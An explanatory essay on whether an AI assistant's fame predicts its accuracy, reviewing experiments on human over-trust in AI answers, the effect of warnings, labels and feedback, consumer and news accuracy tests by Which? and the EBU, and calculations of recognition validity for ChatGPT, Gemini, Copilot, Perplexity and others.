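A person can choose the better of two assistants and still believe many wrong answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a famous assistant gets 70 of every 100 tax questions right and an unknown one gets 60 right. Someone who has heard only of the famous one and follows the recognition heuristic will pick the better assistant. If she then accepts every answer, she will believe 30 wrong answers in every 100, ten fewer than if she had picked the unknown assistant.

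### From "better than the other" to "reliable"

The heuristic gives her a ranking. To act on an answer she needs a further belief, that the higher-ranked assistant is right often enough, and how often is enough depends on what she could gain or lose. Say that the woman with the desk will save $100 if she claims the deduction correctly and will lose $300 in penalties and fees if she claims it wrongly. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, her expected result from claiming is:

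(.70 × $100) − (.30 × $300) = −$20

At 90% it would be:

(.90 × $100) − (.10 × $300) = +$60

She breaks even if the assistant is right 75% of the time. If she believes the famous assistant is right 90% of the time but it is actually right 70% of the time, a claim she should not make will look worthwhile. Knowing that the assistant is better than its rival doesn't help, because its accuracy could still be below 75%.

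A user who ranks a famous assistant above another can conclude that it is right about 90% of the time only if she also has some idea of how good the other one is. If she assumes that any assistant on the market is right about 85% of the time, and that the famous one is better than most, she will end up near 90%. Some people do seem to make such assumptions. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) cites research in which people wrongly presumed that AI products already had official safeguards. Most of the over-trust in this example would then come from her opinion of AI in general, and the name would add only a few percentage points.

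An experiment could test whether judging one assistant better than another leads people to think it is reliable. One group would estimate how many of 100 questions ChatGPT would get right. Another group would first choose between ChatGPT and an assistant they had never heard of, and then make the same estimate. If choosing ChatGPT makes it seem more reliable, the second group's estimates should be higher.

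Researchers have hardly studied whether trust in a well-known assistant leads people to believe its wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and notes that the effect of a branded interface is understudied. The existing experiments mostly measure how far people trust an AI's answers without a famous name attached. People trust these answers a lot, so over-trust doesn't depend on the step from ranking one assistant above another to believing what it says.

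### Experiments that measure over-trust and over-reliance

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how often people expected a model to be right with how often it was. Each of their 301 American participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

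When the models gave their ordinary explanations, participants generally overestimated how often the models were right. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants' estimates differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. People who thought they knew the subject did no better than people who didn't.

Participants also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, a typical participant's estimate was higher for the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. So the models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached participants.

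How much participants over-trusted the models is less certain than their failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant whose expectations were reasonable for ordinary questions would look too trusting on this set. All three models are also old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes on the same questions.

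#### Medical answers of doubtful quality

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 participants each, using 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers.

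In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, though they felt fairly confident. In another, participants who didn't know who had written the answers rated the AI's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the advice.

An answer could be classed as "inaccurate" because three of the four physicians replied "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, even if none replied "no". The doctors' answers were hurried forum posts of about 47 words, some with typing errors, so they set a low standard for comparison. The result still shows that people can trust a doubtful medical answer with no name attached.

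#### Answers to questions people would have left blank

Both of those experiments measured beliefs. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured what people do with wrong advice. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always reply that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that were unlikely to be in a language model's training data, and used a model that answered nearly all the questions incorrectly.

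In the first experiment, participants without AI advice left 36% of the questions unanswered. Those who could ask the AI left 6%. In a later one, participants also rated their confidence:

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Questions left unanswered | 17% | 1% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 |

Participants answered correctly about a third as often with access to the AI as without it, yet felt more than twice as confident. The rise in confidence suggests they believed the answers and were not just filling in the form.

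Participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Most people have probably found AI assistants helpful with questions about films, so it was reasonable to follow the advice. The experiment shows how people behave when an assistant is wrong, but it did not measure how often assistants are wrong.

In related experiments by Shaw and Nave, described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, an AI gave correct advice on some reasoning puzzles and wrong advice on others. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that when the 359 participants in one experiment consulted the AI, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

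### Other reasons for believing an answer

If people believe anonymous AI answers this readily, something other than a famous name must contribute to their trust, although some participants may have assumed that any AI was ChatGPT. Researchers could separate a name's effect from these other influences by showing people the same answers under different names and also varying one other factor at a time.

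#### Confident wording and long answers

Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations for 179 of their participants. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' trust rose with each step up in stated confidence.

Participants also trusted longer explanations more. The long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. The barest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra words didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the barest ones.

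In an experiment by Kim and others, described by Blanchard and colleagues, adding an explanation made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Adding sources made people rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

Length can't be the only explanation, because the AI's medical answers in the study by Shekar and colleagues were no longer than the doctors'. Participants found the AI's answers slightly easier to understand (about 4.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the doctors').

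Researchers could test the effects of wording and name separately by showing people a nine-word answer and a long, confident one, each under both ChatGPT's name and an invented name. People will trust the long answer more under either name if wording matters, and they will believe both answers more under ChatGPT's name if the name matters.

#### Good experience

People may trust ChatGPT because it has served them well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant's record affects trust in its next answer. In their largest experiment, 420 students answered 30 tricky questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then got an AI's advice on five of them. On the first four of those five, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with the others. Half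 of the students learned the correct answer after each question.

On the fifth question, the AI always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure of (95% on average). Some students discussed the questions with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

| AI's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
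|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The AI's record made a large difference to students who got feedback, but no significant difference to those who didn't. Among students without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% to drop a correct answer.

The first row shows that good experience can lead to over-reliance. Students who had seen the AI get four questions right were the most likely to believe it when it was wrong. Their trust was reasonable, but four right answers did not guarantee that the next one would be right.

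Jones and colleagues argue that trust in AI mostly starts high and falls with evidence of errors, rather than building up. In another of their experiments, with adults recruited online, the AI won 74% of its disagreements on the very first question, even though it was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time. But a good record raised that figure to 90%, so trust can also grow. These participants had probably used AI assistants before the experiment and brought their expectations to the first question.

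The persuasion rates are also higher than we should expect from ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. An assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake may defend it less forcefully when a user objects.

Outside a laboratory, people often judge their experience by how satisfied they were, which is a poor substitute for feedback. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which people chose cars with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. The participants found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A user could therefore build up "good experience" from wrong answers.

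To separate the effects of experience and recognition, researchers could invent an assistant, let some participants use it and learn that its answers were right, and show others only its name. If only experience increases trust, the first group should trust its next answer more than people who have never encountered the assistant, and the second group should not.

#### The belief that machines are objective

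There is only weak evidence that people trust AI answers because they think a machine has no opinions or interests. In the experiment with labelled news comments, *Label Over Logic?* also reports how logical people found the comments that contained faulty reasoning. On a five-point scale, people rated these comments 3.35 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI and 2.40 when there was no label. The human label made people more lenient, while the AI label made little difference.

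Shekar and colleagues found something similar with medical answers. People trusted the AI's accurate answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor.

Further evidence comes from an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which some of the advisers were people. The researchers described every adviser only as "an advisor". Of the participants who had a human adviser, 53% thought it was an AI. The human advisers persuaded those participants about as often as they persuaded the ones who guessed correctly (51% and 47%). AI advisers were much more persuasive than human ones (83% compared with 65% across all questions), so what the AI wrote seems to have mattered more than the belief that a machine wrote it.

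These studies don't rule out trust in machines as an explanation for every kind of question. People may think a machine is a poor judge of an argument about the news and still trust it with a calculation. But that trust should benefit an unknown assistant as much as ChatGPT, since both are machines. If people trusted an answer more under one assistant's name than the other's, the difference would need another explanation.

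#### The effort of checking

A person may accept an answer because checking it takes too much effort. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, participants asked the AI for help slightly less often (4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4), and the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. So some of the over-reliance came from not trying very hard. But these participants were still right about half as often as people with the same incentive and no AI (33%).

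Lack of effort also can't easily explain why access to AI raised people's confidence from 30 to 76. Someone who copies an answer to save time has no reason to feel more confident that it is right.

A 2026 Reuters Institute survey of 27 countries and territories gives some evidence of how often people check chatbot answers in everyday life. In the survey, 9% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something. However, people may overstate how often they check, and those who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news.

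An assistant's name could still affect how much effort people put into checking its answers. Researchers could test this by showing answers under ChatGPT's name or another name, putting the same source link under each, and counting the clicks. If only the effort of checking matters, people will click equally often under either name. Fewer clicks under ChatGPT's name would mean that the name made people less careful, as Jansen and colleagues suspected the names of major search engines did.

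### Can warnings and labels correct misplaced trust?

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that an attempt to correct trust might change: whether a person doubts an answer, checks it, and acts on it. Most experiments record only whether people act on the answer, though several have found that doubt can increase without much change in what people do. Jones and colleagues found something similar in an experiment without feedback. Students realised that an assistant that had always been wrong made more errors than one that had always been right, but the wrong one persuaded them about as often (89% compared with 90%).

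#### General warnings

The most common remedy is a notice that the assistant can make mistakes, and it seems to do very little. Hoem and Ervik (2025), in *A new future of information retrieval?*, ran a survey experiment in Norway on trust in ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia. Respondents thought Google was more reliable than ChatGPT and about equally helpful. Some also read that ChatGPT warns users about incorrect information, but this had no measurable effect on their trust, possibly because they already knew it.

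Hoem and Ervik also found that people who had used a tool often and for a long time trusted it more, which may help explain Google's lead.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a similar outcome from a randomised trial with medical students. In diagnostic exercises, students who saw the standard warning took ChatGPT's advice about as often as students who didn't.

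More specific warnings can change opinions a little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to agree with its users. A label saying only that the system was an AI made no difference. Labels that disclosed its tendency to agree lowered people's trust in its performance by about a tenth of the normal spread between ratings, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from Spearing and others, whose warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

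In the invented example, a general warning could at most lower the woman's expectation from 90 correct answers to 70. That would remove her over-trust and might stop her claiming for the desk. But the warning would apply equally to all 100 answers, so it couldn't help her find the 30 wrong ones. If it made her reject answers at random, she would reject more right ones than wrong ones.

The company that posts a disclaimer about an assistant usually also advertises it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing can undo the doubt the disclaimer is supposed to create.

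#### Traffic lights and other trust labels

Pfeuffer tested a label that rates each product instead of warning about all of them. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants, each with an invented brand name and logo. Some products had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. The label supposedly summarised how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI.

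Trust and people's intention to use the product both rose steadily from red labels to green. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label. The labels didn't change how people rated the brands afterwards, perhaps because each person had seen 16 unfamiliar logos and couldn't remember which colour each one had.

People rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow label. When they had no familiar name or other information, they assumed that an AI product was middling. People may therefore trust an unknown assistant a fair amount from the start, which would limit how much trust a famous name could add.

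The labels may have had a strong effect partly because participants had just read what the colours meant, and the pictures and slogans told them little else about whether a product was trustworthy. Participants also never used the products, so the experiment can't show whether a red label would stop someone believing a wrong answer. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so people had no good reason to trust the green products more. A label corrects trust only if somebody has measured the right thing. Even an accurate green label describes the product as a whole and, like a name, stays the same from one answer to the next.

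Labels on individual answers could avoid that problem, but the results so far are modest. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several indicators attached to a chatbot's answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics. Participants gave the highest trust ratings to answers with a confidence rating or a source, but the type of indicator explained about 0.3% of the variation in ratings, and whether the answer was correct explained about 0.2%. Once participants learned which answers were correct, correctness affected their ratings most and the effect of the indicators largely disappeared.

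Expressing uncertainty in the wording of an answer may work better than adding a separate label. Steyvers and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the explanations had always matched the models' internal confidence, with "I am not sure" appearing only on doubtful answers. Participants would have judged the models' accuracy better and told right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers wouldn't have improved, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. Without this adjustment, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

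#### Prompts to check

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts that made people think about an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they accepted it. People who examined the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered "what if" questions missed the most. This was the only significant difference in missed errors between groups. Evidently, prompting people to think is not enough on its own, and what they are prompted to think about matters.

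Slowing people down can also make them reject good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with an AI's help. The experiment tested a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each sometimes reduced over-reliance, but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

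Telling people *where* an assistant tends to fail looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that Blanchard and colleagues review, descriptions of a system's typical mistakes helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A notice that an assistant often confuses the rules for employees and the self-employed would help the woman with the desk more than a notice that it can be wrong.

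General training in AI may not be enough to keep people from being misled by an assistant's errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

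#### Feedback

The largest improvements came when people found out whether they had been right. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback cut the success of the assistant that was always wrong from 48% to 21%. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that Shaw and Nave combined immediate feedback with a 20-cent bonus in an experiment with 450 people. Participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, up from 20%. That experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but money alone had only a modest effect on the people answering film questions.

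Feedback on an assistant's answers is hardest to get where people most need it. Someone who asks for a recipe will find out whether it works when they cook it. But someone who deducts a desk from their taxes on ChatGPT's advice may not hear from the tax office for two years, if ever. If they hear nothing, they will probably count the answer as correct.

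## Are the best-known AI assistants the most accurate?

More people have heard of ChatGPT than of any other assistant, but in two recent tests by Which? it scored lower than Gemini and Copilot. Perplexity, which far fewer people know, came first in one of those tests and joint last in the other. Recognition therefore looks like an unreliable guide to accuracy among the assistants the public knows. It probably works better when one of the options is a model hardly anyone has heard of.

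### Two tests with consumer questions

In September 2025, Which? asked several assistants the same 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included advising people to see a doctor or other professional when necessary. Which? then combined the marks into a score out of 100.

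In 2026, Which? asked the free versions of four of these assistants 15 personal finance questions and marked the answers in much the same way. The table shows the scores alongside awareness figures from Zou for American AI users and from the Reuters Institute for British adults.

| Assistant | Heard of it (US AI users, 2026) | Heard of it (UK adults, 2025) | Score on 40 consumer questions (2025) | Score on 15 money questions (2026) |
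|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 53% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 45% | 68% | 66% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 56% | 55% | – |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 6% | 71% | 60% |

(Which? also tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but neither survey asked whether people had heard of them.)

An assistant can earn marks for a clear, relevant answer that contains a mistake and lose them for a correct answer without a warning, so ChatGPT's score of 64% doesn't mean that it got 64% of its answers right. But the ranking on accuracy alone seems to have been similar. Perplexity had the highest accuracy marks in 2025. In 2026, Gemini led on accuracy with 67%, followed by Copilot with 66%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity both got 58%.

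Results also varied widely between questions, which the overall scores don't show. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a question from the 2025 test about investing a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake, but Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score, corrected it.

The top scorer also gave some bad advice. When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, both ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees for something people can do for free. Every assistant made the rules on compensation for cancelled flights sound more favourable to airlines than they are.

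### Tests with news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a much larger test in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about news, in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of answers from four AI assistants had at least one significant issue. Gemini did worst, with at least one such issue in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

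Gemini did poorly on news but came second of five assistants on Which?'s consumer questions in the same year. Its news result was poor mainly because of sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions. An answer can describe an event correctly but credit the wrong broadcaster, so the result doesn't show that Gemini got the most facts wrong. Across all four assistants tested on news, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

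Two later tests suggest that errors on news remained common in 2026. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January, from ChatGPT to lesser-known ones such as Pi and Le Chat, on 10 false claims spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Because this figure combines the assistants' results, it doesn't show whether the better-known ones were more accurate than the lesser-known ones, but users of all four had reason to check the answers.

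### Estimating recognition validity

Recognition validity (α) is how often the recognized name is the better option in pairs where only one name is recognized. Neither Which? nor the survey researchers calculated it, so the estimates here are new calculations from their published figures.

Take Perplexity and Gemini in the 2025 test. Perplexity scored higher, so the recognition heuristic gives the wrong answer to anyone who has heard only of Gemini. If we again assume that people know each name independently of the other, the American awareness figures give:

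know only Gemini (wrong choice): .958 × (1 − .468) = .510

know only Perplexity (right choice): .468 × (1 − .958) = .020

So about 51% of American AI users would choose wrongly between these two by following recognition, and 2% would choose rightly. The rest know both names or neither. The same calculation for all ten pairs gives:

| Higher score in 2025 | Lower score in 2025 | Know only the higher scorer | Know only the lower scorer |
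|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Gemini | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Perplexity | Copilot | 10.0% | 41.9% |
| Perplexity | ChatGPT | 0.5% | 52.6% |
| Perplexity | Meta AI | 10.6% | 41.2% |
| Gemini | Copilot | 20.4% | 3.3% |
| Gemini | ChatGPT | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini | Meta AI | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Copilot | ChatGPT | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| Copilot | Meta AI | 17.8% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | Meta AI | 22.4% | 0.9% |
| **Total, before rounding** | | **107.1** | **235.7** |

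From the two totals:

α = 107.1 / (107.1 + 235.7) = .31

When an American AI user had heard of only one assistant in a pair, the one she knew had the lower score about seven times in ten. She would have picked the higher-scoring assistant more often by tossing a coin, and more often still by choosing the one she didn't know.

Following recognition reduced accuracy less than an α of .31 suggests, because α counts a one-point loss the same as a sixteen-point loss. In the pairs where the heuristic applied, the known assistant averaged only about 2 points lower than the unknown one.

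These figures are also averages across people who know different names. On this test, α is 1 for someone who has heard of every assistant except Meta AI and 0 for someone who has heard of every assistant except Perplexity.

#### The 2026 test reverses the result

Only four of the five assistants were in both tests. For those four, α rises from well below one half in 2025 to well above it in 2026, if we leave out the tie between ChatGPT and Perplexity:

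| Assistants and test | α with US awareness | α with UK awareness |
|---|---|---|
| All five, 2025 test | .31 | .27 |
| Four in both tests, 2025 test | .17 | .20 |
| Four in both tests, 2026 test | .74 | .59 |

The missing tie doesn't explain the change, because leaving the same pair out of the 2025 calculation still gives an α of only .22 with American awareness and .25 with British awareness.

Perplexity accounts for the whole reversal, because it fell from first place in one test to joint last in the other. Gemini beat Copilot and Copilot beat ChatGPT in both tests, and α for those three alone is .44 with American awareness figures from either year. Far fewer people know Perplexity than the others, so it appears in most of the cases where someone knows only one of the two assistants being compared. Its rank therefore largely determines whether recognition predicts accuracy.

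### Why the estimates are fragile

Perplexity's lead in 2025 was small, at 2 points over Gemini and 3 over Copilot. If the gap between two assistants varied by about 20 points from one question to the next, chance would typically move the average gap by about 3 points over 40 questions and by about 5 over 15. If Perplexity had scored 67% instead of 71%, it would have come third, and α for the five assistants would have been .55 instead of .31.

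Luck affects the 2026 result even more. Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of any ranking based on them. ChatGPT and Perplexity also tied. Using American awareness figures, α for the four assistants would have been .80 if ChatGPT had won by a single point and .55 if Perplexity had won.

The assumption of independence matters less. If we assume the other extreme, that everyone who knows the lesser-known name in a pair also knows the better-known one, the American estimates of .31, .17 and .74 become .24, .10 and .81. Each moves further from one half, so the difference between the two tests grows.

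A more serious problem is that the American estimates combine American awareness with British scores. In the 2026 test, Which? found that the assistants often gave American information unless the question mentioned the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, described a rule on pre-existing medical conditions that UK travel insurers don't generally use. Which? rightly treated such answers as failures for British users, but an American might have found some of them accurate.

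The British awareness figures avoid that mismatch, and the Reuters Institute collected them in June 2025, three months before the first test. That makes .27 the best-matched estimate for the five assistants. The .59 for 2026 is less reliable, because more British people have probably heard of Perplexity since the June survey. Zou's survey covers only people who use AI, while the Reuters Institute's covers adults in general.

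Different settings might have changed the scores. OpenAI told Which? that in its own tests, ChatGPT gave different results with the search tool switched on. OpenAI has an interest in defending its product, but web search could plausibly help with questions about current savings rates. Which? also does not report hiding the assistants' names from its experts, so a famous name could have influenced the marks, though not enough to put ChatGPT first.

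Both tests also took place before OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released their newest models in the autumn of 2026, and a new test could rank the assistants differently. The evidence so far doesn't show whether recognition is better or worse than a coin toss for picking the more accurate assistant. It does count against the idea that the better-known assistant is reliably more accurate.

### Famous assistants against obscure models

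All of the assistants in these tests come from well-funded companies, and nearly half of American AI users have heard of even the least known one. Recognition may be a better guide to accuracy in a group that includes models the public has never heard of.

Many of those are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with the best closed models available to the public. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability.

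On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Using another index, the research organisation Epoch AI similarly estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

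Neither Zou nor the Reuters Institute asked whether people had heard of Kimi, but it is surely less famous than ChatGPT. If most obscure models are weaker than the famous assistants, including them in the comparison makes recognition a much better guide. Suppose we add a sixth assistant to the 2025 test, one that nobody has heard of and that is worse than the other five. Anyone who chooses an assistant she recognizes over this one will be right, so α rises from .31 to .68. If we added five such assistants, α would be .90.

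Nobody in this example has learned a new name, and the original five assistants are no more accurate than before. We can also raise α by making the class smaller. Removing Perplexity from the 2025 test raises α with American awareness to .63, twice the figure for all five assistants. An estimate of how well recognition predicts accuracy for "AI assistants" therefore means little unless we know which assistants it covers.

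An obscure assistant can also lag behind the leader and still outscore other famous ones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that when Kimi came out in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on another of its indexes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, at 58. Someone who chose OpenAI's model over Kimi because they recognized only OpenAI's would have picked the weaker one on that index.

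That advantage may not have lasted. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places on Epoch AI's index. Still, the heuristic fails if an obscure model outperforms the particular famous assistant a person knows, even if other famous assistants rank higher.

Few people may have heard of Ergo, but nearly everyone has heard of Amazon. If a user thinks of Ergo as Amazon's assistant, she recognises both of the options she is comparing and can't use the heuristic.

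### Accurate at what?

Even with the same assistants and the same 15 questions, α depends on which score from Which? we use. With American awareness figures, α is .80 for both relevance and ethical responsibility, .47 for clarity and .03 for honesty. Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all scored 69% for honesty, while ChatGPT, which nearly everyone knows, scored 65%. Ties don't count, so the only pairs left are those in which ChatGPT scored lower.

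These differences depend on a few percentage points, and new questions could change them. The contrast between money and news is harder to attribute to chance. In the three pairs that include Gemini, α is .88 for the 2026 money questions, where Gemini came first, and .12 for the broadcasters' news questions, where it came last. If someone has heard of Gemini but not Perplexity, choosing the one she recognizes would be a good way to get help with a pension but a poor way to get properly sourced news.

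Tests of more demanding work produce yet other rankings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects and GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%.

About 20% of American AI users have heard of ChatGPT but not Claude, and fewer than 1% have heard of Claude but not ChatGPT. If each assistant ran on the model in Anthropic's table, α for this pair would be .04. But the older Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 17.9% of the projects, a lower rate than GPT-6 Astra's. If Claude ran on that model instead, α would be .96.

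This example calls for caution because Anthropic chose which results to publish about its own product, and its table doesn't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can use Claude Fable 5.2 only on paid plans, not in the free version of Claude. Completing freelance projects is also different from answering questions correctly. The closest test of that in Anthropic's table is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%.

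Different assistants came first in other tests. In Anthropic's own table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 on business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on Epoch AI's general index in October. Gemini 4 Argon scored lower, although Gemini had beaten ChatGPT in both of Which?'s tests.

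The accuracy scores on money questions are the most relevant of these results for the woman with the desk. Gemini scored nine points higher than ChatGPT, but on 15 questions written for British users, so she can't infer from them which assistant is more accurate about her own country's rules on home offices.

A top ranking also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

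## What makes a name a good or bad guide to accuracy

A known name is a good sign of accuracy if accurate assistants tend to become better known than inaccurate ones. Whether they do depends on how people hear about them. People may learn of an assistant from a friend, a news story or an advertisement, or because it appeared in an app they already had. A friend's recommendation is the most likely of these to depend on accuracy, but the friend has to know which answers were right.

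### Friends, news stories and default settings

If people recommend accurate assistants and complain about inaccurate ones, the accurate ones should gain users and become better known. But people first have to notice mistakes, and then find out whether another assistant would have made them too. Which? found that 23% of people who searched with AI often or always checked one AI tool's results against another's, compared with only 11% of less frequent users.

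Word of mouth favours whichever assistant already has the most users. Suppose 80% of an accurate assistant's one million users recommend it, while half of a less accurate assistant's ten million users do. The less accurate assistant still gets five million recommendations, compared with 800,000 for the more accurate one, so far more people will hear its name.

News coverage is a useful guide to city size because large cities produce more news. An AI assistant's accuracy seldom attracts coverage in the same way. R1, the model that made DeepSeek known, was capable, so the coverage partly reflected its quality, but much of it focused on a Chinese company seeming to threaten American dominance in AI. Perplexity came top in the 2025 Which? test even though few people had heard of it at the time.

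An assistant can also become known for bad answers, as Grok did when it praised Hitler. Goldstein and Gigerenzer compare human reliance on recognition with the feeding habits of wild Norway rats. In Bennett Galef's experiments, rats smelled an unfamiliar food on a neighbour's breath, then later ate both that food and another new one before an injection made them ill. Afterwards they avoided the food they had not smelled on their neighbour. Rats followed a neighbour's diet even when the neighbour was visibly sick.

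A familiar name is a better guide to accuracy when people remember why they know it. Many of those who had heard of Grok in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey distrusted it. But Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, during the last days of the survey, so anyone who had read about that had little time to forget it. *All Publicity is Good Publicity* (Simons and Chabris) argues that once people forget that a name became familiar through bad news, they tend to treat the familiarity as a good sign.

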